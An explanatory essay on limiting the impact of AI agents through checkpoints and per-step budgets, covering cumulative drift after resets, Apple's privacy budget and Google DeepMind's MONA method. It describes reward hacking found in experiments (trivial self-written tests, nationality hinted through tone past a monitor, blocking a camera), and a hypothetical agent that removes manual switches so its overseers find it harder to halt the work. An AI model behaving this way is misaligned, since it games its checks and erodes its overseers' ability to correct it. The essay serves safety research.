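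Software can avoid some half-finished states. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) proves, for a formal model of an agent's software, that stopping and restarting never leaves an update partly applied. If the agent stops after 10 complete updates, it restarts with exactly those 10. This guarantee would help with a substation's control program, but it doesn't cover a cable that a crew has already cut.

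Waiting for approval can do harm too. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. The robotaxi company Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human to confirm this. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in so quickly that a backlog formed. Some of the resulting delays added to the congestion, although Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the outage. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he blamed Waymo's management for being unable to help so many cars at once and thought it should have suspended the service sooner. He said the problem didn't look like a software failure in the cars.

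Waymo eventually paused the service and directed the cars to pull over and park. It is much better to place a checkpoint where a car is parked than where it is approaching a junction. If the review board in the electricity project meets once a month, the network has to stay safe for a month after every step, and longer if the board has several reports to read.

### Goals that divide well and goals with a jump

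Repairs are easy to divide. A crew that replaces 40 of 100 worn transformers and then stops has made 40 useful repairs and left the other 60 no worse than before. Rolling out a new system district by district also works well if the old and new versions can run side by side. Research can often be divided too, because each experiment produces a result that people can use or check before they pay for the next one.

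Other goals include a step that can't be divided. Preparation for a rocket launch has many stages, but the rocket can't stop halfway to orbit while a committee decides whether it should continue. Someone who publishes dangerous information can't take it back. A country that changes which side of the road people drive on has to switch everyone at once, because switching 10 percent of drivers first would be far worse than doing nothing.

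Most large projects contain both kinds of work, and the electricity project is no exception.

| Part of the project | If the board refuses to let it continue | How well it divides |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing worn transformers | The new ones keep working | Well |
| Testing new shortage rules in a simulator | The results are still useful | Well |
| Installing control software town by town | Old and new towns coexist if their software is compatible | Well, with preparation |
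| Rerouting a valley's lines | The valley keeps its power if the old lines stay live until the new ones work | Well, with preparation |
| Closing the manual control room | The staff may have left, and their skills with them | Badly at the end |
| Applying new shortage rules nationwide | Districts following different rules could make a shortage worse | Badly |

Engineers can make some large steps smaller. They could keep the manual control room open for a year after the new software takes over, or have the whole country rehearse the new shortage rules while the old ones remain in force. Maintaining two systems costs money, but it makes a refusal to authorize the next step much less disruptive.

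If a jump remains, the board could grant a larger budget for that step. Turner argued that when a goal needs a high-impact plan, raising the budget gradually means that the first plan to reach the goal will have no more impact than necessary. But a budget large enough for a national switch-over may also allow a national blackout, and the board would see the results only after the whole country had changed. The agent could instead prepare everything and let a person start the switch-over. That would give someone a last chance to stop, but it wouldn't reduce the consequences of going ahead.

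The budget could instead exempt whatever follows from a finished task, but Arbital explains that this would allow too much. An agent that cures cancer wouldn't lose points because patients recover, hospitals earn less and the population grows. But if an AI painted cars with self-copying machines, the exemption would also cover the machines' continued spread. The obvious difference is that people want the recoveries and not the machines, but a measure that relied on this difference would need information about what people value.

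### Whether division makes low-impact agents useful

An agent limited to small effects can achieve a large goal by dividing it into small steps. For example, an agent that may replace only one transformer per step can still replace every transformer in the country, given enough steps and approvals. The complaint that small effects mean small achievements still holds for goals that require an indivisible step with more impact than any budget the board would grant.

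It also remains valid if the agent can't do anything useful within a single step. Partly for this reason, Shah doubted that a measure could be objective (independent of human values), safe and useful at once, where "useful" meant that the AI could still do most of what people already use AI for. Turner's list covered the first two requirements in detail but left out the third. To show why this mattered, Shah described a measure that gives every action a penalty of 2 and doing nothing a penalty of 0. Since no task is worth more than 1 point, the agent never acts. Shah argued that this measure still meets every requirement on the list except being a natural concept.

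Shah thought AUP might have a milder form of this problem. People might be comfortable with the agent making one paperclip, the action that sets the unit of impact, but slightly more likely to switch it off after it did anything else. Being switched off would reduce the agent's ability to achieve almost every goal, so every action except making the paperclip could count as too much impact.

Shah also doubted that an objective measure could recognize every catastrophe. If people had cared enormously about being better than machines at board games, then AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, would have been a disaster. A measure that doesn't account for human values would have no basis for forbidding it. Turner replied that people could still switch off such a program and keep playing, whereas real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve a wide range of goals.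 Turner added that critics had found methods that AUP rules out, but no goal that it makes impossible. Turner's first point is a fair answer to the Go example, but the lack of a counterexample is weak evidence because researchers have tried AUP only in simple games.

Working in steps makes Shah's third requirement easier to meet, because the measure only has to allow one substation at a time rather than a national network. The requirement still applies, because an agent that does nothing in each of 200 steps makes no progress toward the goal. The scheme also relaxes the demand for objectivity. The measure can still be independent of human values, but the board considers them and can refuse a step that scores well but looks wrong. Overman and Bayati went further by building overseers' opinions into the penalty itself. By itself, dividing the goal improves safety only by adding the chance to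 stop between steps, which helps little if a single step can cause a catastrophe.

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, raised a different objection. AUP aims to prevent catastrophic side effects, which is easier than preventing all bad ones. Dai argued that even if it succeeds, people couldn't safely use an agent that relied on AUP alone for ordinary goals, such as inventing a better widget or making someone more successful. They would have to reserve it for reducing the risk of human extinction, where they might reasonably accept lesser damage. Dai thought researchers often didn't make clear whether they meant "safe for general use" or "safe enough" for that special purpose.

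Matthew Barnett's *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* suggests a more modest use, building early AIs that do limited tasks and aren't meant to change the world on a large scale. An agent that replaces one town's software at a time seems to fit that description. But Dai's objection also applies here, because rebuilding an electricity network is an ordinary goal and a town can suffer serious harm without any catastrophe. If the agent cuts the power to a clinic for an hour, it may stay well within its one unit. The board can read about the outage at the next checkpoint and forbid a repeat in the next town, but the clinic's patients will already have gone without power.

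## What a reset does to the total

The clinic's outage counts against the agent's budget only until the next checkpoint. If the board approves another step and resets the count, the agent starts again with a full unit of budget, and an outage in the next town won't count as a repeat. The usual form of the scheme makes the agent stop when its accumulated impact within a step reaches the limit, but it sets no limit on the total across steps.

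### The account before a reset

AUP penalizes changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Within one period, these penalties add up, and the agent can't cancel them with later actions or lower the total by splitting its work into smaller pieces.

Suppose the agent could expect a score of 0.8 on some other goal. One action lowers this to 0.5, and the next raises it to 0.7. The change is 0.1 if the designers treat the two actions as one, and 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 if they treat them separately. When all the changes go in the same direction, the sum of the separate changes equals the overall change. The sum is never less than the overall change, so an agent gains nothing by replacing one large action with a thousand small ones.

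Turner also had to make past penalties count. Suppose each press of a button adds a 0.1-point penalty, and the agent expects pressing it to earn 0.5 points on its task. The agent would never plan more than five presses, because the penalties would then exceed the gain. But if the button keeps failing and the agent counts only future penalties, each new press still looks worthwhile, and the agent could go on pressing forever. Turner therefore subtracted all past penalties from the score of any plan that involves acting, but not from the score for doing nothing. After five failed presses, a sixth would score 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the agent stops.

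Turner cleared these past penalties at the end of each period and suggested a period of about 100 years, far longer than the agent would need to plan for. The period has to be finite because, over an endless one, the long-term impact of making one paperclip would probably shrink to zero. The budget is measured in units of that impact, and if the unit were zero, the agent would do nothing. A window that always covered the next 100 years wouldn't work well either, because the agent might judge the same plan differently as time passed.

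A checkpoint scheme with resets makes these periods much shorter, perhaps a month each. The agent with the faulty button can then press it five more times after every approval. An agent can now also gain by splitting up its work. The two actions with impacts of 0.3 and 0.2 would together exceed a budget of 0.4, but both are allowed if a reset falls between them.

### How large the total can grow

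Let B be the budget for each step, and let w₀, w₁, …, wₖ be the world at the start and after each of k steps. For simplicity, assume that only the agent changes anything. Then

impact(w₀ → wₖ) ≤ impact(w₀ → w₁) + … + impact(wₖ₋₁ → wₖ) ≤ kB

The first inequality holds for any measure in which the direct distance between two worlds is never greater than the distance through a third. The second holds because each step stays within its budget. After 200 steps of one unit each, cumulative impact could therefore reach 200 units.

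If a disaster requires a total impact of 60 units, an agent with a budget of 1 unit per step can't cause it before step 60, and an agent with a budget of 0.1 can't cause it before step 600. A small budget is useful because it guarantees the board a minimum number of checkpoints before the disaster. But no per-step budget above zero keeps the total below 60 forever. The board could fix the number of steps in advance and choose the budget accordingly, but it would then be limiting the total as well as each step.

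The bound is a worst case, and the actual total depends on how the steps' effects combine. Suppose each step has an unintended effect of 0.4 units along a single scale.

| Direction of the unintended effects | Total after 200 steps |
|---|---|
| Each step reverses the one before | 0 |
| Each step goes either way at random | Typically about 6 |
| Every step goes the same way | 80 |

The middle figure is 0.4 times the square root of 200, the usual rule for random steps. Resets would be fairly harmless if this were the normal case. Two hundred contractors might well make different mistakes, and many would cancel out. But a single agent with a slightly wrong goal is more likely to make the same mistake every time, which is the case the low-impact approach was meant to guard against.

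### Crossing the line at step 150

Suppose each step in the electricity project uses 0.9 of its one-unit budget. The work the board asked for accounts for 0.5, and the other 0.4 makes the country more dependent on the agent's software. The agent removes a few manual switches, retires a few procedures and leaves a few experienced operators with nothing to do, so they find other jobs. When the added dependence reaches 60 units, too few people can still run the network by hand or train others to do it, and the damage is irreversible.

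| Step | Impact used in this step | Count after the reset | Total drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0 | 40 |
| 149 | 0.9 | 0 | 59.6 |
| 150 | 0.9 | 0 | 60 |
| 200 | 0.9 | 0 | 80 |

The project crosses the line at step 150, with 50 steps left. Every step has stayed within its budget, so the limit has never stopped the agent. The figures for step 150 also match those for step 1.

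If the engineers divided the same work into 400 steps, each with half the budget, each step would add 0.2 units of drift. The damage would become irreversible at step 300, still three-quarters of the way through the project. The board would have twice as many chances to stop the work, but each report would show half as much drift.

Without a reset, an agent with one unit of budget for the whole project would use 0.9 in the first step and have to stop early in the second. The engineers need the reset so that an agent with a small budget can finish a large job. It works by letting cumulative impact exceed the budget, and this applies to drift as well as to the impact people want.

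### Fixed and stepwise baselines

Whether the drift shows up depends on the baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines in small games. Its main impact measure, relative reachability, is the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach each possible state of the world.

In one game, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal nearby. In another, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. These were the results for the version of relative reachability that also penalizes making a state slower to reach:

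| Baseline | Did the agent leave the sushi alone? | Did the rescued vase stay safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: the world at the start | No | Yes |
| Fixed: the world if the agent had never acted | Yes | No |
| Stepwise: the world if the agent had skipped its last action | Yes | Yes |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt because someone eating it would be an irreversible change. With the inaction baseline, it rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to be smashed. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so keeping it intact counted as a continuing impact. The stepwise baseline avoids this because it penalizes each change once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by reversing the change later.

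The stepwise baseline clearly performed best in these two games, but neither game tested for harm that builds up slowly. Lindner and colleagues point out that this baseline ignores everything the agent did before its latest action. Applied to whole steps of the electricity project, it would give a drift of 0.4 at step 150, compared with 60 for a fixed baseline, because both sides of its comparison already include the effects of the first 149 steps.

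However, a fixed baseline could make the agent undo good work. Suppose the agent replaces an old power line that would have failed in the second year and left a town without electricity. From that year on, the town's having electricity is a difference from the world without the project, so the agent could reduce its penalty by cutting the town off.

Another of Turner's objections to measuring from the start was that the world with the agent and the world without it keep diverging. As the years pass, the agent has more and more reason to preserve the opportunities of a world that no longer exists.

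A fixed baseline also doesn't fit well with a reset. After the first step, the network is 0.9 units from where it would have been, and after the second it may be 1.8 units away. Setting a counter to zero doesn't change that distance, so the next measurement would show the agent over its limit again. To give the agent a fresh budget, the engineers would have to count only the increase since the last checkpoint, which would leave out the earlier drift, as a stepwise baseline does.

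### Undoing things within a step

People sometimes want the agent to undo what it has done. In an example that Lindner and colleagues discuss, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind could blow in and knock over a vase. If the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty, the penalty gives it no reason to close the door.

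As a compromise, Naiff and Goel consider comparing a whole stretch of the agent's actions with doing nothing from the start of that stretch. This is close to a checkpoint scheme that moves the baseline forward once per step. If the agent lays a temporary cable and removes it before the checkpoint, the cable adds little or nothing to the final difference. The agent may also undo good results within the step, but Naiff and Goel think this might be tolerable over a short time. Reversing a change from years ago can do much more harm, because people may have made decisions based on it.

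The compromise suits temporary work, but it doesn't help with drift, since each new stretch starts from a world already changed by all the earlier ones. It also misses effects that appear after a stretch ends.

Another proposal, made by Krakovna and others in 2020, keeps the fixed baseline but rewards the agent for as long as its task remains complete, which gives it a reason to leave the rescued vase where it is. Lindner and colleagues object that the agent would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it would then lose the reward. The reward might also be large enough to outweigh harmful side effects, and many tasks, such as running a power network, are never complete. Lindner and colleagues concluded in 2021 that researchers still needed a baseline that would allow useful undoing but prevent harmful undoing.

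### The winding road

A stepwise baseline can also go wrong when doing nothing would cause a crash, as on the highway. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent driving along a winding road could spill coffee in the car without penalty, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

The opposite error occurs when the designers also count the future effects of each action. Each turn of the wheel that keeps a car in its lane prevents a crash, so it counts as a large impact even though the car has hardly changed the world. If each turn used 0.3 units, an agent with a budget of one unit could take only three bends before it had to stop.

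An agent that balances an electricity network's supply and demand would have the same problem, and could use up its budget in minutes. The engineers would probably make the budget much larger in response, which would also allow changes unrelated to balancing. A stepwise baseline could therefore count routine corrections far too heavily and fail to count the drift at all, even within the same project.

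Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default than doing nothing, such as following the road. They acknowledge that such a default is hard to define without tailoring it to the task. For a power network, the engineers could perhaps use the existing automatic controls as the default, as long as the agent hasn't replaced them.

### Effects that arrive late

Some actions cause damage only after the step ends. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, and the vase falls off the end two moves later. Right after the action, the vase is intact. By the time it breaks, the vase on the belt is already part of the stepwise baseline, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

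The usual remedy, which AUP also uses, is to assume that the agent does nothing after the action and compare the result with a future in which it did nothing at all. The vase breaks only if the agent puts it on the belt, so the agent pays for the breakage immediately. Turner's method compares the two futures at a single later time, so it can miss anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues instead combine all later times into one value for each future:

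value = (1 − γ)(V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

Here Vₙ is how well the agent could do on some goal, or how easily it could reach some state, after n moves of doing nothing. The discount γ is slightly less than 1, so later effects count for less. If γ is 0.99, permanent damage that begins after 500 moves has less than 1 percent of the weight of the same damage beginning now. This could be a serious problem if each move takes a minute and the damage takes a year to begin.

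The projection also depends on how accurate the agent's predictions are. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing, which was possible because the games in their experiments were so simple. The agent in the electricity project would have no such model. Suppose that in step 12 it installs software with a fault that will shut down several substations six and a half years later. If it predicts the fault, the shutdowns count towards the impact of step 12. If it doesn't, the substations fail during step 90, when the faulty software is already part of the baseline, so the failure isn't counted in any step. If the agent then repairs the software, the repair uses up some of the budget for step 90.

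Lindner and colleagues point out another weakness in assuming that the agent does nothing after its current action. If the agent jumps, for example, the projection leaves out any preparation for landing. They suggest projecting what the agent would actually do next. This makes sense for a jump but is risky at a checkpoint, because the board may refuse the next step. An agent that has disconnected an old line shouldn't get credit for the new line it plans to install next month.

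Turner saw that even when a period lasts a century, the penalty covers less and less of the long-term impact as the end approaches, and an agent could find ways to delay effects until afterwards. With monthly resets, the end of a period is never more than a month away. The engineers could avoid part of this problem by projecting far ahead even when the steps are short. For example, they could count everything the agent expects to follow from a one-month step over the next 50 years. The projected impact would still disappear from the total at the next reset, but it would first have used up some of the budget for the step that caused it.

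Naiff and Goel also describe how work passed to other agents can escape some of these penalties.

### A series of low-impact AIs

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. Their warning also applies to a single agent with resets. An agent that starts every step with a zero count and a new baseline is much like a series of new AIs, because its penalty at each step doesn't include the impact of earlier steps.

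Armstrong and Levinstein proposed making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they produce, so that none has a reason to prepare half of a dangerous plan and rely on another to complete it. This would prevent one kind of accumulation, but drift doesn't require the AIs to rely on each other. If 150 of them each push 0.4 units in the same direction, the total is 60 even if they are indifferent to one another. In the asteroid design, the indifference of the two AIs even allowed their tiny impacts to combine into a huge one.

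Indifference is also impractical when the steps build on each other. An agent laying the second half of a power line has to take into account where the first half ends.

Armstrong and Levinstein described their proposal as a patch for one problem and wanted a proof that no others remained. They observed that people stop patching an idea when they can't think of any more reasons why it is unsafe, even though it may still be unsafe.

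### Apple's daily privacy budget

Data privacy offers a real example of what happens when a budget keeps renewing. *Differential privacy* is a way of collecting statistics about many people while protecting each of them, usually by adding random noise to the data. Its privacy loss, ε, limits how much an observer can learn about one person from their data. It can multiply the observer's odds for some fact about that person by up to e^ε. When someone contributes data repeatedly, the losses add up, so many small losses can make a large total.

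Apple began using differential privacy in 2016 to learn, for example, which emojis people typed most. The company didn't publish its settings, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked them out from the software. They found these limits for the first four types of data:

| Type of data | Loss per item | Items allowed per day | Loss allowed per day |
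|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emojis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | | | 16 |

The privacy loss for each item was within the range that researchers typically use. But Apple's software added a new allowance every day and had no lifetime limit, so the total it permitted was 16 times the number of days since the user had agreed to share data, or 5,840 after a year. The actual maximum was 6 per day on the Mac version that Tang and colleagues studied, where the links feature didn't seem to be working yet, and 14 per day on an iPhone version.

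This was a top-up rather than a reset, because unused allowance carried over. Someone who typed no emojis for 20 days would have an allowance of 20 items. Either way, the long-run limit is a fixed amount multiplied by the number of periods, as in kB.

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, explained to Wired in 2017 how quickly such losses could add up. Suppose a phone reports every day whether its owner has a one-in-a-million medical condition, with a loss of 14 per report. Since e^14 is about 1.2 million, one report could raise an observer's odds that the owner has the condition from one in a million to roughly even. A second report could make the observer almost certain.

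Apple disputed many of the findings, including the values of ε. It told Wired that users had chosen to share the data. It also said the researchers were wrong to add up the losses for different types of data, because Apple didn't link those types. Apple said it didn't build profiles of people over time and discarded identifying information such as IP addresses. Aleksandra Korolova, one of the researchers, replied that differential privacy is supposed to protect people even if the company collecting the data behaves badly. Apple could change its other safeguards without telling anyone.

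Apple's objection to adding up different types of data is reasonable if nobody can link them, but it doesn't address how privacy loss accumulates over time. For emojis alone, the permitted loss grew by 1 every day without limit. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* acknowledges that many observations of a single user could in theory reveal something about that person's activity. It sets a budget for each contribution, such as an ε of 4 for emojis, and limits people to one or two contributions a day for each feature. It also says Apple keeps the data for at most 18 months, but it gives no lifetime limit on privacy loss. Google claimed a lifetime limit of 8 or 9 for a similar system in its Chrome browser, according to Wired.

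Apple's approach is common. *Continual counting with gradual privacy expiration* (2024) explains that organizations often refresh a privacy budget after a set time, however much they have used, because the data is still useful. The engineers in the electricity project would reset the impact budget for a similar reason, because the work isn't finished.

The reported privacy loss for a single contribution can also be wrong. In *Auditing Apple's DifferentialPrivacy.framework*, Chourasia, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested two more recent versions of the Mac software and found that 5 of the 9 mechanisms they audited broke their privacy guarantees. Adding up the official figures would therefore have understated the total loss, just as adding up an agent's reported impacts would understate its total impact if the measure missed some of its effects.

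Apple's best defense was that it had other protections besides the budget. If a company deletes old records and never links the rest, an observer may be unable to combine them, and the real loss of privacy may be far smaller than the permitted total. The electricity project has no equivalent protection, because the effects of all 200 steps combine in the same network even if nobody records them.

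## Whether the agent plans beyond the next checkpoint

So far, the drift in the electricity project has come from a mistake that the agent kept repeating. An agent that looks beyond the next checkpoint could also cause the drift on purpose, since a country that depends on the agent's software will find it harder to halt the work. The impact budget doesn't rule this out, because it limits how much the agent changes in each step, whatever the agent's reason.

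### What an agent gains by looking ahead

An agent's *planning horizon* is how far into the future it considers the consequences of its actions. If the horizon ends at the next checkpoint, the agent has no reason to prepare for later steps. If the agent instead values the finished network, it may choose each step for its later effects, including those on the board's future decisions.

Suppose the agent is working on step 40, and the board has a 1 percent chance of halting the project at each checkpoint from then on. The agent can expect to complete about 79 of the remaining 160 steps. Removing the last manual switches in one region might use only 0.1 units of the budget, but it would make halting the project more disruptive, and the chance of a halt might fall to 0.5 percent. The agent could then expect to complete about 110 of the 160 steps. An agent that values only step 40 gains nothing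 from the extra 31 steps, so it would leave the switches alone if removing them took any effort.

The drawback of a short horizon is that someone else has to plan ahead. Otherwise, the agent might install software in one town that can't communicate with the next town's, just because it was slightly cheaper.

### Rewarding results or approving actions

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things, receives a numerical reward, and gradually does more of whatever earned a high one. The reward can depend on results or on an overseer's opinion of each action. Developers also decide whether rewards that arrive later reinforce the earlier actions that led to them. Each combination encourages different behavior:

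| | Later rewards reinforce earlier actions | Each action earns only its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for results | Any plan that ends in a good-looking result, even if nobody understood it | Quick results, even if they make later work harder |
| Approval of each action | Actions that look sensible and also set up high rewards later | Actions that the overseer expects to turn out well |

Rewarding an agent for results works well when the reward is exactly what people want, as in a game of Go. In other settings it can lead to *reward hacking*, where the agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists training on outcomes alone as one cause of reward hacking in agents that do long tasks.

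Even if the overseer approves each action, the agent can learn a series of actions that each look sensible but together achieve something the overseer would have refused. This can happen if later rewards still reinforce earlier actions.

### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a way to prevent this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The paper's senior author was Rohin Shah, the critic of impact measures.

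"Myopic" means short-sighted. MONA trains the agent on one action at a time, and the overseer's approval carries the judgment about the long run. The two training rules are:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: favor the action with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …
- MONA: favor the action with the highest value of r₀ + A

Here r₀ is the reward for the current action, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for later actions. As before, γ is a discount. A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the current action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

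With invented numbers, the agent might have three options in one town:

| Option | Reward now | Later rewards | Overseer's approval | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, incompatible software | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Compatible software, manual switches kept | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Compatible software, manual switches removed | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

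An agent that considered only the immediate reward would install the cheap software. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors removing the switches, because that makes it harder for the board to refuse later steps. MONA favors installing compatible software and keeping the switches.

This works if the engineers see no good reason to remove the switches, even if they don't detect a plot. But if they thought removal would simplify later work and rated that benefit at 0.6, the option would total 1.3 and score highest under MONA too. The method therefore depends on an overseer who can foresee where an action leads.

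Farquhar and colleagues also prove that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the immediate situation, its current reward and its current approval. They trace which effects of an action can change the total that training maximizes, and under MONA that total includes no later rewards. A MONA agent could still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

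MONA trains the agent to be indifferent to what it will achieve later, much as each AI in Armstrong's laser design ignores what the other contributes.

### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which an agent could gain by setting up a later action. In their main comparisons, they gave two agents the same feedback and varied only whether later rewards reinforced earlier actions.

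In the first environment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward depended on the share of tests it passed, with a small penalty for length.

After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the agent had learned to make its own tests trivial. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more reward, but MONA did better on separate, high-quality tests.

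The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it to be a bad programmer. They believe this instruction affected its learning in subtle ways.

In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

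The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The agent with ordinary training scored well above that, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For example, it praised the very low debt-to-income ratio of a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year, but warned that an English teacher with identical finances had very little disposable income. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, this agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

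The researchers also gave the summaries to a separate, untrained copy of the model. Early in ordinary training, that copy could use the hints nearly as well as the agent could. Later, the agent learned to write hints that helped it in its own second step more than they helped the copy, so it was preparing its own later work even though the task had only two steps.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with a box and then push in both boxes for twice the reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports these results from the data that the original team released:

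| Behavior after training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Pushed in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Failed | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and it learned to stop. MONA can therefore remove a bad plan that an agent has already learned, as well as keep it from discovering one.

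The results are similar in all three environments, but the researchers designed those environments to make multi-step hacking likely. They also tried a game in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, expecting ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents experimented with collusion but never did it consistently, so the researchers couldn't test whether MONA would have prevented it.

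### What performance the agent loses

A MONA agent usually earns less of the measured reward, because its training doesn't maximize the total. Whether it also does a worse job depends on how well the reward matches what people want. In the programming test it did a better job, and in the loan test the researchers wanted a score of 0.4.

The main loss is good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A human overseer would have rated the move low, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In the electricity project, the agent might miss a cheaper network layout because no engineer could see in advance why it would work.

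Even so, the agent can do better than the people who guide it. Suppose the overseer rates each action by how well an expert would do if they took over right after it. The expert's own choice is one of the options, so the highest-rated action must be at least as good. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that always takes the highest-rated action does at least as well as the expert on the measured reward. If the overseer instead rates each action as if a perfect planner would take over, the agent behaves optimally. Real overseers can only approximate these ratings.

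In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. They thought developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking, and that better monitoring was a cheaper first response. They intended MONA mainly for systems with strongly superhuman abilities, whose plans people might be unable to evaluate.

### How much work to reward at once

In these experiments, MONA usually rewarded a single action or response, but a step in the electricity project may contain thousands of actions. If developers rewarded a month of work as one unit, the agent could learn to plan across the whole month. Farquhar and colleagues recommend units small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and well below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable harm within a single unit.

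In the Camera Dropbox experiments, agents with longer planning horizons were better at the task but also more likely to block the camera. When random errors were added to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, though there was still a range of horizons at which it did the job without cheating. Designers are therefore under pressure to let the agent plan more for itself when the overseer has poor foresight.

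In a modified version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could safely be. Outside a game, nobody knows how many actions the shortest harmful plan requires, so engineers would have to guess cautiously.

A short horizon can't guarantee safety either. The first stage of a harmful plan may earn a high reward on its own, and the agent can then carry out the rest without having planned it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than having an agent search for such plans. That seems right for elaborate schemes, which few agents would carry out by accident.

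Drift can happen without an elaborate plan. If removing the manual switches saves a little money in every town and the overseers see no objection, a MONA agent will remove them in every town, and the drift will be the same as if the agent had planned it. MONA removes one motive for drift, but it doesn't measure impact or keep a running total of it. The engineers would still have to foresee the shortage of skilled operators from the start.

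An impact budget could help with cheating within a single action, which MONA doesn't address. In the programming experiment, for example, the agent could have written a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. A budget would limit the damage from one such trick, while MONA would remove the incentive to spread a trick across several steps. The MONA experiments didn't include an impact budget, so they don't show how well the combination would work.

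### Keeping results out of the reward

The review board can sensibly use the results of one step to decide whether to allow the next, but MONA loses its advantage if developers also use those results to reward earlier actions.

Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan environment. They had an unchanging copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used the copy's score as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the copy's decisions followed the hints. The agent could still gain by influencing whoever finished the job, even though that was no longer its later self.

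Overseers can evaluate an action for approval in several ways. The safest is to predict how they would finish the task themselves and ask whether the action helps. This is very restrictive, because they must be able to complete the whole plan. It is usually more practical to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task.

Asking a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, allows more ambitious plans but adds a risk. In the loan example, traders might notice the hidden hints and bet that the agent would score well, without telling anyone why. In the most extreme case, the overseer runs the whole task in the real world and uses the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

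The engineers would therefore need to keep the forecasts used to train the agent separate from the inspections used to decide whether the project continues. This separation could be hard to maintain over several projects. If a company kept the models whose projects appeared to go well and replaced the others, it would be selecting for long-run results even if it had trained every model with MONA.

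### Replacing the human overseer

People can't rate every action in a long training run, so developers would probably train another model to predict human approval. Heath tried a simple version in Camera Dropbox. One classifier estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behavior, and another estimated how likely it was to be part of the camera trick. The difference between the two estimates served as the approval.

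In the best run, the agent never used the camera trick, but it pushed in one box as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under perfect approval. Training lasted 1,536 steps, whereas the original experiments ran for about a million. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. With more training, the agent might become competent and honest, or it might learn to cheat. Heath also ran most settings only once.

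### Whether short-horizon training gives short-horizon goals

The proof about incentives concerns what training rewards, so a trained agent may still have acquired a goal that extends beyond the next checkpoint. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, and add that if developers give a model a "character", the model may pursue plans that its MONA training never encouraged.

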